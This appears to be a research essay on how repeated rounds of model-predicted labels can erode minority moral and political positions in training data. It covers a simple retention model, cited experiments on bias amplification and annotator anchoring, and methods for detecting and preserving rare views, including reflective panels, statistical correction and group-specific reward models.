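The closest experiment on moral questions is a single training run. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and had a small language model argue each one from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, judged in pairs which was better argued, and trained on those judgments. Afterwards it was more consistent on ambiguous dilemmas from a separate test, where reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of a problem slightly more often. The researchers didn't measure whether minority positions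 became rarer. For repeated rounds of predicted labels, the experiment mainly suggests that labels can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

### A simple model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose 10% of people hold a minority position after reflection. Let m(t) be the position's share of the training labels in round t, with m(0) equal to the true 10%. In every later round, a fraction g of the labels are fresh human labels and the rest come from the predictor. The retention factor s is the fraction of the position's share that survives one round of prediction and retraining. The next share is then

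m(t+1) = g m(0) + (1 − g) s m(t)

If s is 0.8 and the developer collects no fresh labels, the position loses a fifth of its share each round. Its share falls from 10% to 8%, 6.4%, 5.1%, 4.1% and then 3.3% after five rounds.

With fresh labels, the share settles at the point where they replace exactly what prediction removes. Setting m(t+1) equal to m(t) gives

long-run share = g m(0) / (1 − (1 − g)s)

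| Retention factor | After five rounds, no fresh labels | Long run, 10% fresh labels | Long run, 50% fresh labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 | 3.3% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

If s is 0.8, people need to supply about 17% of the labels for the position to keep half of its original share, and about 64% for it to keep nine tenths. Having people supply 64% would use up most of the savings from predicting labels.

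The model leaves out sampling drift, and it assumes that fresh labels are accurate and that people's considered views don't change. Its weakest assumption is probably that s is the same in every round.

### Does each round lose the same fraction?

The loss could stop after the first round. If s is 0.8 in the first round and 1 afterwards, five rounds leave 8% instead of 3.3%. This happens when each new predictor can reproduce its predecessor's labels exactly, as in linear regression without a penalty.

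The loss could also speed up. If s drops from 0.8 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, only 0.7% is left after five rounds. Low-temperature sampling has this kind of effect because a view loses a larger fraction of its share as it becomes rarer.

And s can be greater than 1. In the Korean study, GPT-6-sol's personas doubled the support for cash benefits, the less popular position. Repeated training on such labels could make support for it look nearly unanimous.

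Experiments with generated text show more than one of these patterns. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, trained GPT-2 on 1,518 articles about US politics, with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Over ten further rounds, they trained each new model only on articles that the previous model had generated. A classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before any of this training and 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles. The share rose to 67.6% by the sixth synthetic round, then levelled off.

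Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35% throughout. By subtraction, left-leaning articles made up only about 11% of the first trained model's output, although they were a third of its training data. By the sixth round there were almost none. The first round of training and generating therefore caused most of the loss, and later rounds removed most of what remained. The levelling off isn't reassuring, because by then there were few left-leaning articles left to lose.

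GPT-2 is a small, old model, and the researchers used deterministic decoding, which itself introduces a strong bias. The rightward drift probably reflects GPT-2's initial bias. Wang and colleagues cite several studies that found a left-leaning bias in later chatbots, so a loop built on one of those might drift left.

Wang and colleagues also tried three countermeasures, one of which limited both the bias and the decline in text quality when the original articles were balanced, but didn't stop the bias when the chain began with only centrist articles. The version published in 2025 adds simulations in which bias grows without any sampling error. This fits the retention model, where the loss doesn't depend on sample size either.

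The apparent pattern across rounds can depend on the measure. In the biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, a social bias score called SOFA rose in every round, from 0.51 to 1.02, when each biography began with a human-written opening. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing human examples, the score rose to 0.79 by the third round and then fell to 0.71. Another measure, the rate at which the model preferred stereotyped sentences about gender, fluctuated without a clear trend in both versions.

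The starting data also matters. Kovač and colleagues found that the average political lean of generated tweets shifted further when the human tweets leaned strongly to one side. So a developer who measured s on one set of questions could not assume it held for another set, or even for the same set three rounds later.

### Why the loss could compound

A predictor of reflective judgments estimates what people would conclude if they thought for longer, which gives its developer a convenient reason to discount dissent. If it predicts that 95% of people would reach the majority view, the developer can assume that someone who still disagrees after an hour of discussion just needs more time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that the current habit of discarding disagreement in preference data as annotation error already risks removing real differences in values. That habit would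 be harder to challenge with reflective labels, since nobody can say how much reflection is enough.

In the retention model, dropping dissenting human answers as unfinished would make the fresh labels less accurate too. If reviewers drop a quarter of these answers, the minority position's share of the fresh labels falls from 10% to 7.7%. With s at 0.8 and half of the labels fresh, its long-run share is then 6.4% instead of 8.3%. If reviewers used the latest predictor to decide which answers looked unfinished, they would probably drop more dissenting answers each round as the predicted minority share fell.

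A label also leaves out the reason behind it. Suppose the people who hold the third view on the doctor question think that a doctor may lie only if the patient once asked not to hear bad news. A predictor that had read this reason could work out what they would say about other cases, such as whether to tell someone about a genetic risk. A later predictor that had seen only the label would have much less evidence of their view, and would probably predict the majority's answer to the new question.

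Passing on summaries of people's reasons might not solve this. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the US and asked them whether they thought their own view was in the minority. They then had language models summarise the opinions. On the two questions where the researchers compared minority opinions with the rest, every model represented the minority opinions less well. The researchers think that models overlook some opinions simply because few people express them, which would also be true of a shrinking position.

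The developer might not notice any of this, because the purpose of predicting labels is to avoid collecting the true ones, and so nobody compares most predictions with a human answer. Even comparing totals could miss a lot. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that simulated survey respondents can match the distribution of answers to every question while combining the answers in ways that no real person does. On two US surveys, all six models they tested left real respondents without a close simulated counterpart. In the main settings, the models did worse than a crude method that drew each answer independently from the human totals.

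### When people see the model's answer first

Fresh human labels protect a minority view only if annotators choose them independently. To save time, a developer might instead show annotators the predicted label and ask them to correct it.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators, who tagged the themes in excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccination and the pandemic in New York. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Without suggestions, the crowd's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When the annotators saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI didn't prevent the increase. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster than those who worked without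 them, but they felt more confident.

The model's suggestions pulled annotators toward its answer, which wasn't always the common one. One tag, for people who based their vaccination decisions on data, applied to 4 of 200 excerpts when annotators worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions. Someone using the assisted tags to study the community would have thought a rare motive was fairly common.

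Suggestions also inflated the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the tags of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who checked a label loop against the second kind of tags would overestimate the model's accuracy, because the people who made them had largely copied the model.

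If people supply half of the labels in every round but 70% of them adopt the predicted label, only 15% of the labels are independent. With s at 0.8, the minority position then settles at 4.7% instead of 8.3%. The 70% is invented, though the jump in overlap suggests it isn't absurd. However, people may defend a moral conviction more firmly than a choice of tag, and Schroeder and colleagues note that crowd workers could be unusually easy to sway.

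People may also accept a model's output when they know they want something else. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which users have their own preferences, but explaining them to an AI takes effort. Users with common preferences accept the default output, those with more unusual preferences explain what they want, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves. If preferences follow a bell curve and the parameter for the effort of explaining equals their variance, everyone within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, about 61% of users, accepts the default. Users with moderately unusual preferences end up furthest from what they wanted, because they accept an output that someone with more unusual preferences would reject.

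Training the next AI on these outputs can make the default harder to escape, which Castro and colleagues call a homogenization "death spiral". They prove that when everyone uses the AI and preferences are spread symmetrically between fixed limits, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If users can opt out, variety always stays above some minimum. In simulations of this case, variety rose and fell in cycles because dissatisfied users left, their independent work made the training data more varied, and the narrowing started again.

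Their AI makes no learning errors, so the narrowing comes entirely from users' choices. In a label loop, reviewers would opt out by ignoring the suggested label and writing an answer from scratch, and paying them per item would discourage this.

### Could people's own views narrow?

An annotator who accepts a suggested label may still privately disagree with it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that these private views could change too. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. In their account, models learn what people believe and people learn from the models, so beliefs that one side repeats back to the other are mistaken for independent evidence.

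In their formal version, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and the people keep making new, noisy observations. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. On every trip from the people to the AI and back, the weight of an old observation is multiplied by

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh the echoes and everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the echoes grow faster than new evidence comes in, early errors persist, and the probability of converging on the truth is zero. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 if both weights exceed 0.1. A large population doesn't automatically push it above 1, because people tend to give each person less weight as the group grows.

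Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 GPT-4.1-Nano agents. The agents' starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model combined all their opinions into one statement and presented it as expert advice, and the agents revised their views. On every topic, the opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But the prompts told the agents how far to trust the expert, and the agents never received any new evidence, so some convergence was almost guaranteed. Copies of one model may also agree more readily than people would.

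For evidence from real users, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over about a year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also expected the trend to turn downward whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, and their main measure showed this on all three dates they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance.

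Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Users might have brought different tasks to a new version. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of opinions, since people could discuss fewer moral questions and still disagree about them as much as before.

If the hypothesis is right, fresh labels would no longer contain the minority position at its original 10%, which would weaken the only term in the retention model that prevents a complete loss. A new poll would also seem to confirm the predictions.

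### Why the loss could stay small

*LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses a loop much like the retention model, but for systems that recommend products or videos. Each round's data combines fresh human choices with choices that follow the previous model's suggestions, and the next model learns the share of each choice in that data. Han, Hu and Zhang prove that choices become more concentrated on average with every round, meaning that two choices picked at random are increasingly likely to be the same.

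Under the theorem's assumptions, the loss of variety can be small. With 1,000 choices per round, 90% of them from the model, the chance that two choices differ eventually falls by only about 0.5% of its original value, and the expected share of each option doesn't change. In the retention model, this is the case where s is 1 and only sampling drift remains. A label loop with many labels per question could lose equally little variety if the predictor were much better calibrated than the general-purpose models in the single-round tests and the developer sampled the labels or stored the probabilities.

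Keeping the old human labels slows the narrowing even when the predictor is biased. Suppose s is 0.8 and the developer adds an equal batch of predicted labels each round without deleting anything. A position that starts at 10% of the pool still has 7.4% after five additions, compared with 3.3% if each batch replaced the previous one. After 99 additions, it has 4.3%.

A language model also learns about values from its pre-training text, which contains arguments for many minority positions, and a developer can start every round from the same pre-trained model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that models reflect the values of different countries better before post-training than after. It hypothesizes that pre-trained models contain distinct value profiles for different populations. If so, the fifth predictor could still draw on an argument that had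 disappeared from the labels several rounds earlier.

That differs from the OPT-125m experiment, where the model was trained on the material it lost. But a model may contain an argument and never use it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) sampled answers in English from 21 language models at a temperature of 1. Almost all the models' average scores fell on the side of secular-rational and self-expression values, but only 41% of people's preference scores did. If a developer collects fresh judgments by asking people to choose among such answers, those people can't choose a position that none of the answers expresses. Dierking and colleagues found that training on one-sided answers can also damage a model's ability to take the other side, even on request.

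Some narrowing would also be correct, because reflection can reduce disagreement. A minority view's share of the predicted labels could shrink because people have changed their minds or because the predictor has stopped predicting that view for people who still hold it. The developer can't tell which from the labels alone, so they have to ask people who haven't seen the predictions.

### Views that gain support on reflection

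Reflection can also win people over to a minority position, and even a perfect copy of past judgments would then understate the position's support. Suppose a new argument for the third view on the doctor question spreads, and the share of people who accept the view after reflection rises by two percentage points per round, from 2% to 12% after five rounds. If people supply a tenth of the labels each round and the predictor copies the previous shares perfectly, the view has only 4.6% of the labels after the fifth round. With s at 0.8, it has 3.1%. With perfect copying and no fresh labels from people, it stays at 2%.

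A predictor could in principle anticipate the change by learning which arguments tend to persuade people. But most of its examples would be positions that had few supporters and kept few. If 95 out of 100 positions with 2% support stay small after reflection, a predictor that always expects them to stay small is right 95% of the time but misses every position that grows. In simulations of the Shin-Kori poll, five of the six models moved in the wrong direction after receiving information, which gives little reason to expect current models to spot the exceptions.

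Qiu and colleagues mention slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs on which a population could converge. Opposition to slavery was once a minority position in societies that later abolished it. A predictor trained on such a society's considered judgments could have been right about nearly everyone at the time and still have failed to anticipate the later shift in opinion. If its labels had replaced further deliberation, opponents of slavery would have had fewer chances to persuade anyone.

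No experiment has tested this, and the example is selective. Most positions with 2% support never become widely accepted, and many don't deserve to, so a predictor that expected all of them to grow would be wrong far more often. The developer can't use the labels alone to identify the few that will grow, because they all have the same 2% support before people have heard the argument.

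## How can lost minority positions be detected and kept?

Suppose the third view on the doctor question has fallen from 2% to 1% of the labels after five rounds of a label loop. To find out whether fewer people hold the view or the predictor is underestimating how many do, the developer has to ask people who have actually reflected on the question. The figures that developers usually watch may not show that this check is needed.

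### Why the usual figures can look healthy

Accuracy can stay the same while a model moves away from the mix of answers people give. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compares classifiers trained on majority labels with classifiers trained on the full distribution of annotators' answers. On ambiguous photographs, accuracy was 78.5% with majority labels and 78.1% with full distributions, and on a politeness task it was 52.0% with both. But by a standard measure of distance, the majority-label classifiers were further from the annotators' mix of answers than the full-distribution classifiers were, by 47% on the photographs and 19% on politeness.

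Counting the surviving positions is no more reliable. If a predictor assigns 97%, 2.7% and 0.3% to the three views on the doctor question, a batch of 1,000 labels will usually still contain all three. A label can also persist while the content under it changes. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the bag class kept its size while typical bags became rarer.

Models have to be compared with people question by question, because correct totals can hide a failure. In one test, *Same Target, Different Basins* shuffled the annotators' votes among photographs, so each photograph got the votes for another one but the total amount of disagreement stayed the same. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to guessing among ten classes.

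### A panel of people who reflect

A developer could run the following test in every round:

1. The developer recruits a random sample of the population and asks everyone the questions once.
2. A random half, the panel, reads balanced material, discusses it and answers again. The other half, the control group, only answers again after the same interval.
3. The current predictor estimates each panel member's considered answer, and the developer stores these predictions before seeing the real answers.
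4. The developer compares the panel's second answers with the predictions and with the control group's second answers.

Nobody in either group should see a prediction before answering. The panel's answers must also stay out of the training data until the developer has scored the predictions. After that, they can supply some of the fresh human labels the loop needs anyway, as long as the next round has a new panel.

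The control group matters because people change their answers even without reflecting. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 30.1% of participants who reflected on a policy with a chatbot changed their rating of it, but so did 17.4% of those who only watched an unrelated video. Large control groups are feasible, as the two deliberative polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed had control groups of 6,101 and 1,094 people.

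*Before You Poll with LLMs* offers a way to classify the results by how opinions change between the two surveys. Suppose support for a view falls from 5% to 3% in the panel. A predictor that goes from 5% to 1% overshoots, one that goes from 5% to 7% reverses the change, and one that stays at 5% is rigid. The classification requires predictions of people's first answers as well as their considered ones. Models may also need their own control, because in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 16% of the simulated answers changed when the researchers simply asked the survey questions again.

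Old polls could provide a cheap first test. According to *DeliberationBench*, the Stanford laboratory that developed deliberative polling has run more than 150 such polls. But a model may have learned the published results during pre-training, and an old poll can't show what people would conclude now.

### What to measure

The most basic test is to compare each position's share of the panel with its share of the predictions, question by question. The developer should also check how often the predictor identified the people who hold the minority view, since it could get the share right while assigning the view to the wrong people.

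A single number can summarise the gap between the two sets of shares. If p is a position's share in the panel and q its share in the predictions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = sum over positions of p × log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the shares match, and it grows without limit as the predictor's share for a view that people hold approaches zero. On the doctor question, halving the third view's share to 1% and giving the difference to the majority produces a divergence of about 0.004, using natural logarithms. Cutting the third view's share to 0.01% instead produces about 0.086. This measure can detect the loss only if the panel is large enough to include people with the third view, because a position with no supporters in the panel adds nothing to the sum.

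Entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −(sum over positions of p × log p)

The entropy of shares of 88%, 10% and 2% is 0.42 nats, and it drops to 0.33 if the third view disappears into the majority. Entropy can't replace the shares themselves, because it would still be 0.42 if the second and third views swapped shares. It is more useful for checking whether the predictor is uncertain on the questions that divide people. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, the correlation between the models' entropy and the annotators' entropy on a language task was 0.13 with majority labels and 0.28 with full distributions. Even the better models were often uncertain about the wrong items.

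Agreement within demographic groups can reveal flattening. If views on the doctor question are unrelated to demographics, two people from the same group should give the same answer about 78% of the time. If a predictor gives them the same answer nearly 100% of the time, it has lost the disagreement within groups, even if its totals are accurate.

The developer also needs to check that the reasons for a position are kept as well as its name. Panel members can explain their answers, and coders can list the distinct reasons for each position without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Researchers on deliberation call the number of reasons a person can give for each side their "argument repertoire". People who hold the minority view could also read the predictor's version of it and judge whether it matches their own. A long list of reasons doesn't show that the share of people holding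 each position is right. In the Korean simulations, agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during a debate even though their opinions matched the population's poorly.

### How many people does the test need?

Rare positions require large panels. To detect a change from share p₁ to share p₂ between two rounds, each with its own random panel, the developer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

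people per round. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

| Change in a position's share | People per round |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 5% to 3% | about 1,500 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

In the study by Li and colleagues, each considered view cost roughly $10 in wages. At that rate, 1,500 people would cost about $15,000 for each question in each round, not counting the control group.

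Detecting a gap between people and the predictor takes fewer people, because the developer can generate enough predictions to know almost exactly how often the predictor expresses a view. With a panel of about 670 people, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting that a view held by 5% of people appears in only 3% of predictions.

The developer could also pool questions. If 150 people each answer ten questions, the panel yields 1,500 answers, though these carry less information than answers from 1,500 different people. Pooling can detect that minority positions are shrinking on average, but it can easily miss the loss of one particular view. If the developer instead tests 100 positions separately at the 5% level, about five tests will give false alarms if nothing has changed.

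### Real convergence or a prediction error?

Suppose 5% of people hold a view in the first survey. The table shows how to read some possible results, leaving chance variation aside:

| Panel after reflection | Control group, asked again | Predictor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 2% | Reflection reduced support, and the predictor is right |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | The predictor is wrong |
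| 3% | 5% | 1% | Reflection reduced support, but the predictor exaggerates this |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | Something else reduced support, such as news or being asked twice |

The difference between the panel and the control group estimates the effect of reflection, and the difference between the panel and the predictor is the prediction error. A developer who compared the predictor only with people's first answers would see a fall from 5% to 2% in both of the first two rows and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

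The developer should also decide in advance how long reflection lasts, so that nobody can later discard dissenting answers as unfinished.

### Fresh answers, with extra ones from the minority

If the panel shows that the predictor is losing a view, the most direct remedy is to collect more human answers that express it. In the retention model, where a fraction s of a position's share survives each round and people supply a fraction g of the labels, the position keeps its share if it is overrepresented among the fresh labels by a factor of

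(1 − (1 − g)s) / g

When s is 0.8 and half of the labels are fresh, this factor is 1.2, so a 10% position must make up 12% of the fresh labels. If only a tenth of the labels are fresh, the position must make up 28% of them.

The main cost is finding people who hold the minority view. Without screening, collecting 100 considered answers in favour of a view held by 2% of people takes about 5,000 participants, or $50,000 in wages at the same rate. A short survey about related attitudes or experiences could reduce that by identifying likely supporters first.

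A developer may instead want extra examples of a view without changing its share. If the developer samples people who hold the 2% view at five times the normal rate, they make up about 9% of the sample, and giving each of their answers a fifth of the normal weight brings the view back to 2%. The predictor then trains on more of the reasons behind the view.

Either approach depends on good records. For each label, the developer should store whether a person or a model produced it, in which round, whether the person had seen a model's prediction, and how likely that person was to be sampled. These details are easy to record during collection but may be impossible to reconstruct later. Without them, a developer can't guarantee a fixed quota of human data or exclude answers that people copied from a model.

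### Keeping the disagreement in each label

Fresh answers help less if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. *Same Target, Different Basins* compared ways of training models on photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people. Its main error score measures how poorly a model predicts the full distribution of those labels. The score was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.51 with either stored vote shares or a new label drawn from the votes on every training pass.

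Cycling through the individual votes gave a score of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the averaged shares, when each photograph had only ten votes. That comparison rests on five runs, and disagreement over a blurry photograph differs from moral disagreement. Still, a developer who keeps the raw votes can use any of these methods later. *What Majority Labels Hide*, which found less benefit from vote shares, suggests that predicting disagreement may need a separate model.

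The extra annotators cost money, although *Distributions In, Distributions Out* found an improvement with fewer than seven per text on average. Seven is very few for detecting rare views, because a view with 2% support would appear among seven answers on only about 13% of questions.

Recording who gave each answer preserves more information about minority positions. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 annotators, on tasks such as rating offensiveness. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions of that person's answers to new texts. Giving it the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Neither helped with annotators absent from the training data.

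A predictor could estimate how a dissenting person would answer a new question, but only if that person has already answered some questions. Using those answers creates a privacy risk, because a rare opinion combined with a demographic profile could identify someone.

### Correcting the shares with a small human sample

If a developer can't afford human answers to every question, a statistical correction can combine many model labels with a few human ones:

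corrected share = share in the model's labels + average of (human answer − model's label) in the human sample

An answer counts as 1 if it expresses the view and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model assigns a view to 3% of 10,000 people. The developer asks a random 1,500 of them and finds that 5% hold it. The model had assigned it to 3.1% of the same people, which is 1.9 percentage points too low, so the developer adds 1.9 points to the original 3% and gets a corrected share of 4.9%.

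*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extends this to several groups of people at once. Its method uses an initial random sample to find the demographic groups for which the model is least accurate, then collects more human answers from those groups. It divides each correction by the probability of collecting the human answer it is based on, so the extra answers don't bias the result.

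They tested it with GPT-5.2 on 1,000 ratings of how offensive online comments were, using 200 human ratings for the correction. The table shows how far the estimated average rating was from the true one, in percentage points:

| Method | Average over age groups | People aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, with its best prompt | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Correction from a random sample | 3.9 | 5.6 |
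| Correction with targeted sampling | 6.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the correction itself. Targeting helped the oldest group slightly but made the average worse. The benefits were smaller on a politeness task, where one uncorrected prompt did about as well as the targeted method for the oldest group.

For simulated surveys, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also reports that even a small number of human responses can reduce bias when developers use them for this kind of correction. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites evidence that correction, prompting and fine-tuning complement one another. It also cites a fine-tuning method that reduced the human data needed by 53% to 69%.

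These results concern averages, which are much easier to estimate than rare views. A random sample of 200 people would include about four who hold a view held by 2% of the population. If the model's predictions don't help identify them, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, as large as the share itself.

The correction also leaves the individual labels unchanged, so if the developer trains the next predictor on them, the view will keep shrinking even though the developer now knows its true share.

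### Training toward target shares

A corrected estimate can affect the next round if the developer uses it as a training target. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, propose a suitable method called group distributional preference optimization. The model first names a position and then writes an answer that expresses it:

P(answer) = sum over positions of P(position) × P(answer given that position)

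One part of the training moves the probabilities of the positions toward the target shares. The other part teaches the model which answers people prefer, given the position it has named. Ordinary preference training pools opposing preferences, which partly cancel out, and this favours the more common one. Conditioning on the named position keeps the preferences of one position's supporters from offsetting those of another's.

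Yao and colleagues tested the method on artificial dialogues based on an international opinion survey. For questions with US opinion data, they measured the distance between the positions named by Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and the survey shares, where zero means a perfect match. The distance was 0.35 after direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, 0.12 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and 0.07 with the new method. Skipping preference training would therefore have avoided most of the distortion.

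Naming a position didn't guarantee that the model expressed it. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found the named position in only 58% of Pythia's answers after the new training. A developer who counted only the named positions would have missed this.

The method also needs data that states people's positions explicitly, and a separate model for each population. Most importantly for a label loop, the target shares have to come from people. If the developer took them from the previous predictor's labels, the method would closely reproduce that predictor's loss of minority positions.

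### A separate reward model for each group

Another option is to give a minority its own reward model, so that its preferences don't have to compete with the majority's. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and New Zealand. The researchers started from a general reward model and looked for comparisons in which people from a country preferred the answer that the general model scored lower. Their method trains mainly on these disagreements, but gives less weight to the strongest ones. At the basic setting, a comparison is weighted at 37% if the general model scored the rejected answer one point higher, and at 5% if the gap was three points.

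| Training data for each country's model | Accuracy on all comparisons | Accuracy where people disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Disagreements only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Disagreements, strongest ones weighted less | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Oh and colleagues are wary of a high score in the last column because it could mean that a model has become skewed toward extreme preferences. But that column matters more to someone who wants to keep minority positions. The tuned version gained less than a percentage point overall and dropped about 12 points on the disagreements, so choosing settings by overall accuracy would have lost much of what made each country's preferences distinctive. With a larger reward model, the method barely improved overall accuracy.

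Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from every group, and each model can still lose minority views within its group. A model trained on Chileans' preferences may represent the most common ones but not a view that 2% of Chileans hold.

### Does oversampling preserve mistakes?

Rare answers contain a higher proportion of mistakes than common ones. Suppose 2% of people hold the third view and 1% of everyone else selects it by accident. About a third of the answers recorded for that view are then errors, and a developer who gives them all extra weight amplifies the errors too. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their targeted sampling, which also collects extra answers from groups whose members simply disagree a lot with one another.

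In the table from Oh and colleagues, training only on disagreements reduced overall accuracy to 46.9%. Pure noise would normally push accuracy on a choice between two answers toward 50%, so the lower score suggests that the models had also learned to reverse the general model's judgments, even where people agreed with it. Including some ordinary comparisons in the training data would address this.

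Asking people again and requesting a reason would catch most accidental answers but would miss anyone who misunderstands the question the same way both times.

A developer could also end up protecting a position that people would drop on reflection. Suppose 5% of people hold a view at first and only 2% still hold it after discussion. If nobody else adopts it, 60% of the people recruited for holding it will have dropped it. The developer should therefore train on the answers people give after discussion and set the target share at 2% instead of 5%. The sample should also include people who didn't hold the view at first, since some of them may adopt it.

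### Can demographic groups stand in for positions?

Recruiting people by demographic group is a weak way to preserve minority opinions, though it is easier than recruiting by opinion. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had judged the same texts. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

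Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic information mainly helped their model with annotators who had a unique combination of characteristics, so the profile in effect identified the individual. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), however, reports that combinations of characteristics explain a substantial part of the variation. Wang and colleagues also found that demographic information improved estimates for whole groups and populations but did little for individuals.

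Demographic quotas can therefore make a sample more representative on average. But if the 2% who hold the third view are spread evenly across demographic groups, these quotas won't bring in more of them. Mehrotra and colleagues note that developers could group people by ideology, profession or experience instead. For the doctor question, whether someone has cared for a dying relative might be more informative than their age.

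Targeted recruitment also means more work for people in small groups. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that developers should tell them this and pay them accordingly.

### How much weight should a surviving view get?

None of these methods determines how much influence a view should have once it is in the data, but some make the choice explicit. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes jury learning, in which the developer decides which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions. Yao and colleagues allow target shares to come either from counting people's answers or from a deliberate decision about fairness.

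Matching each view's share of the population is a sensible target for a model that describes the population, but it can be a poor rule for deciding how to act. A medical chatbot that followed the third view for a random 2% of patients would reflect the population accurately, but its treatment of those patients would be arbitrary. It could instead explain all three views or follow the patient's own wishes. If the third view is that a doctor may lie only to patients who once asked not to hear bad news, a hospital whose data no longer includes that view may never think to ask patients what they want to hear.
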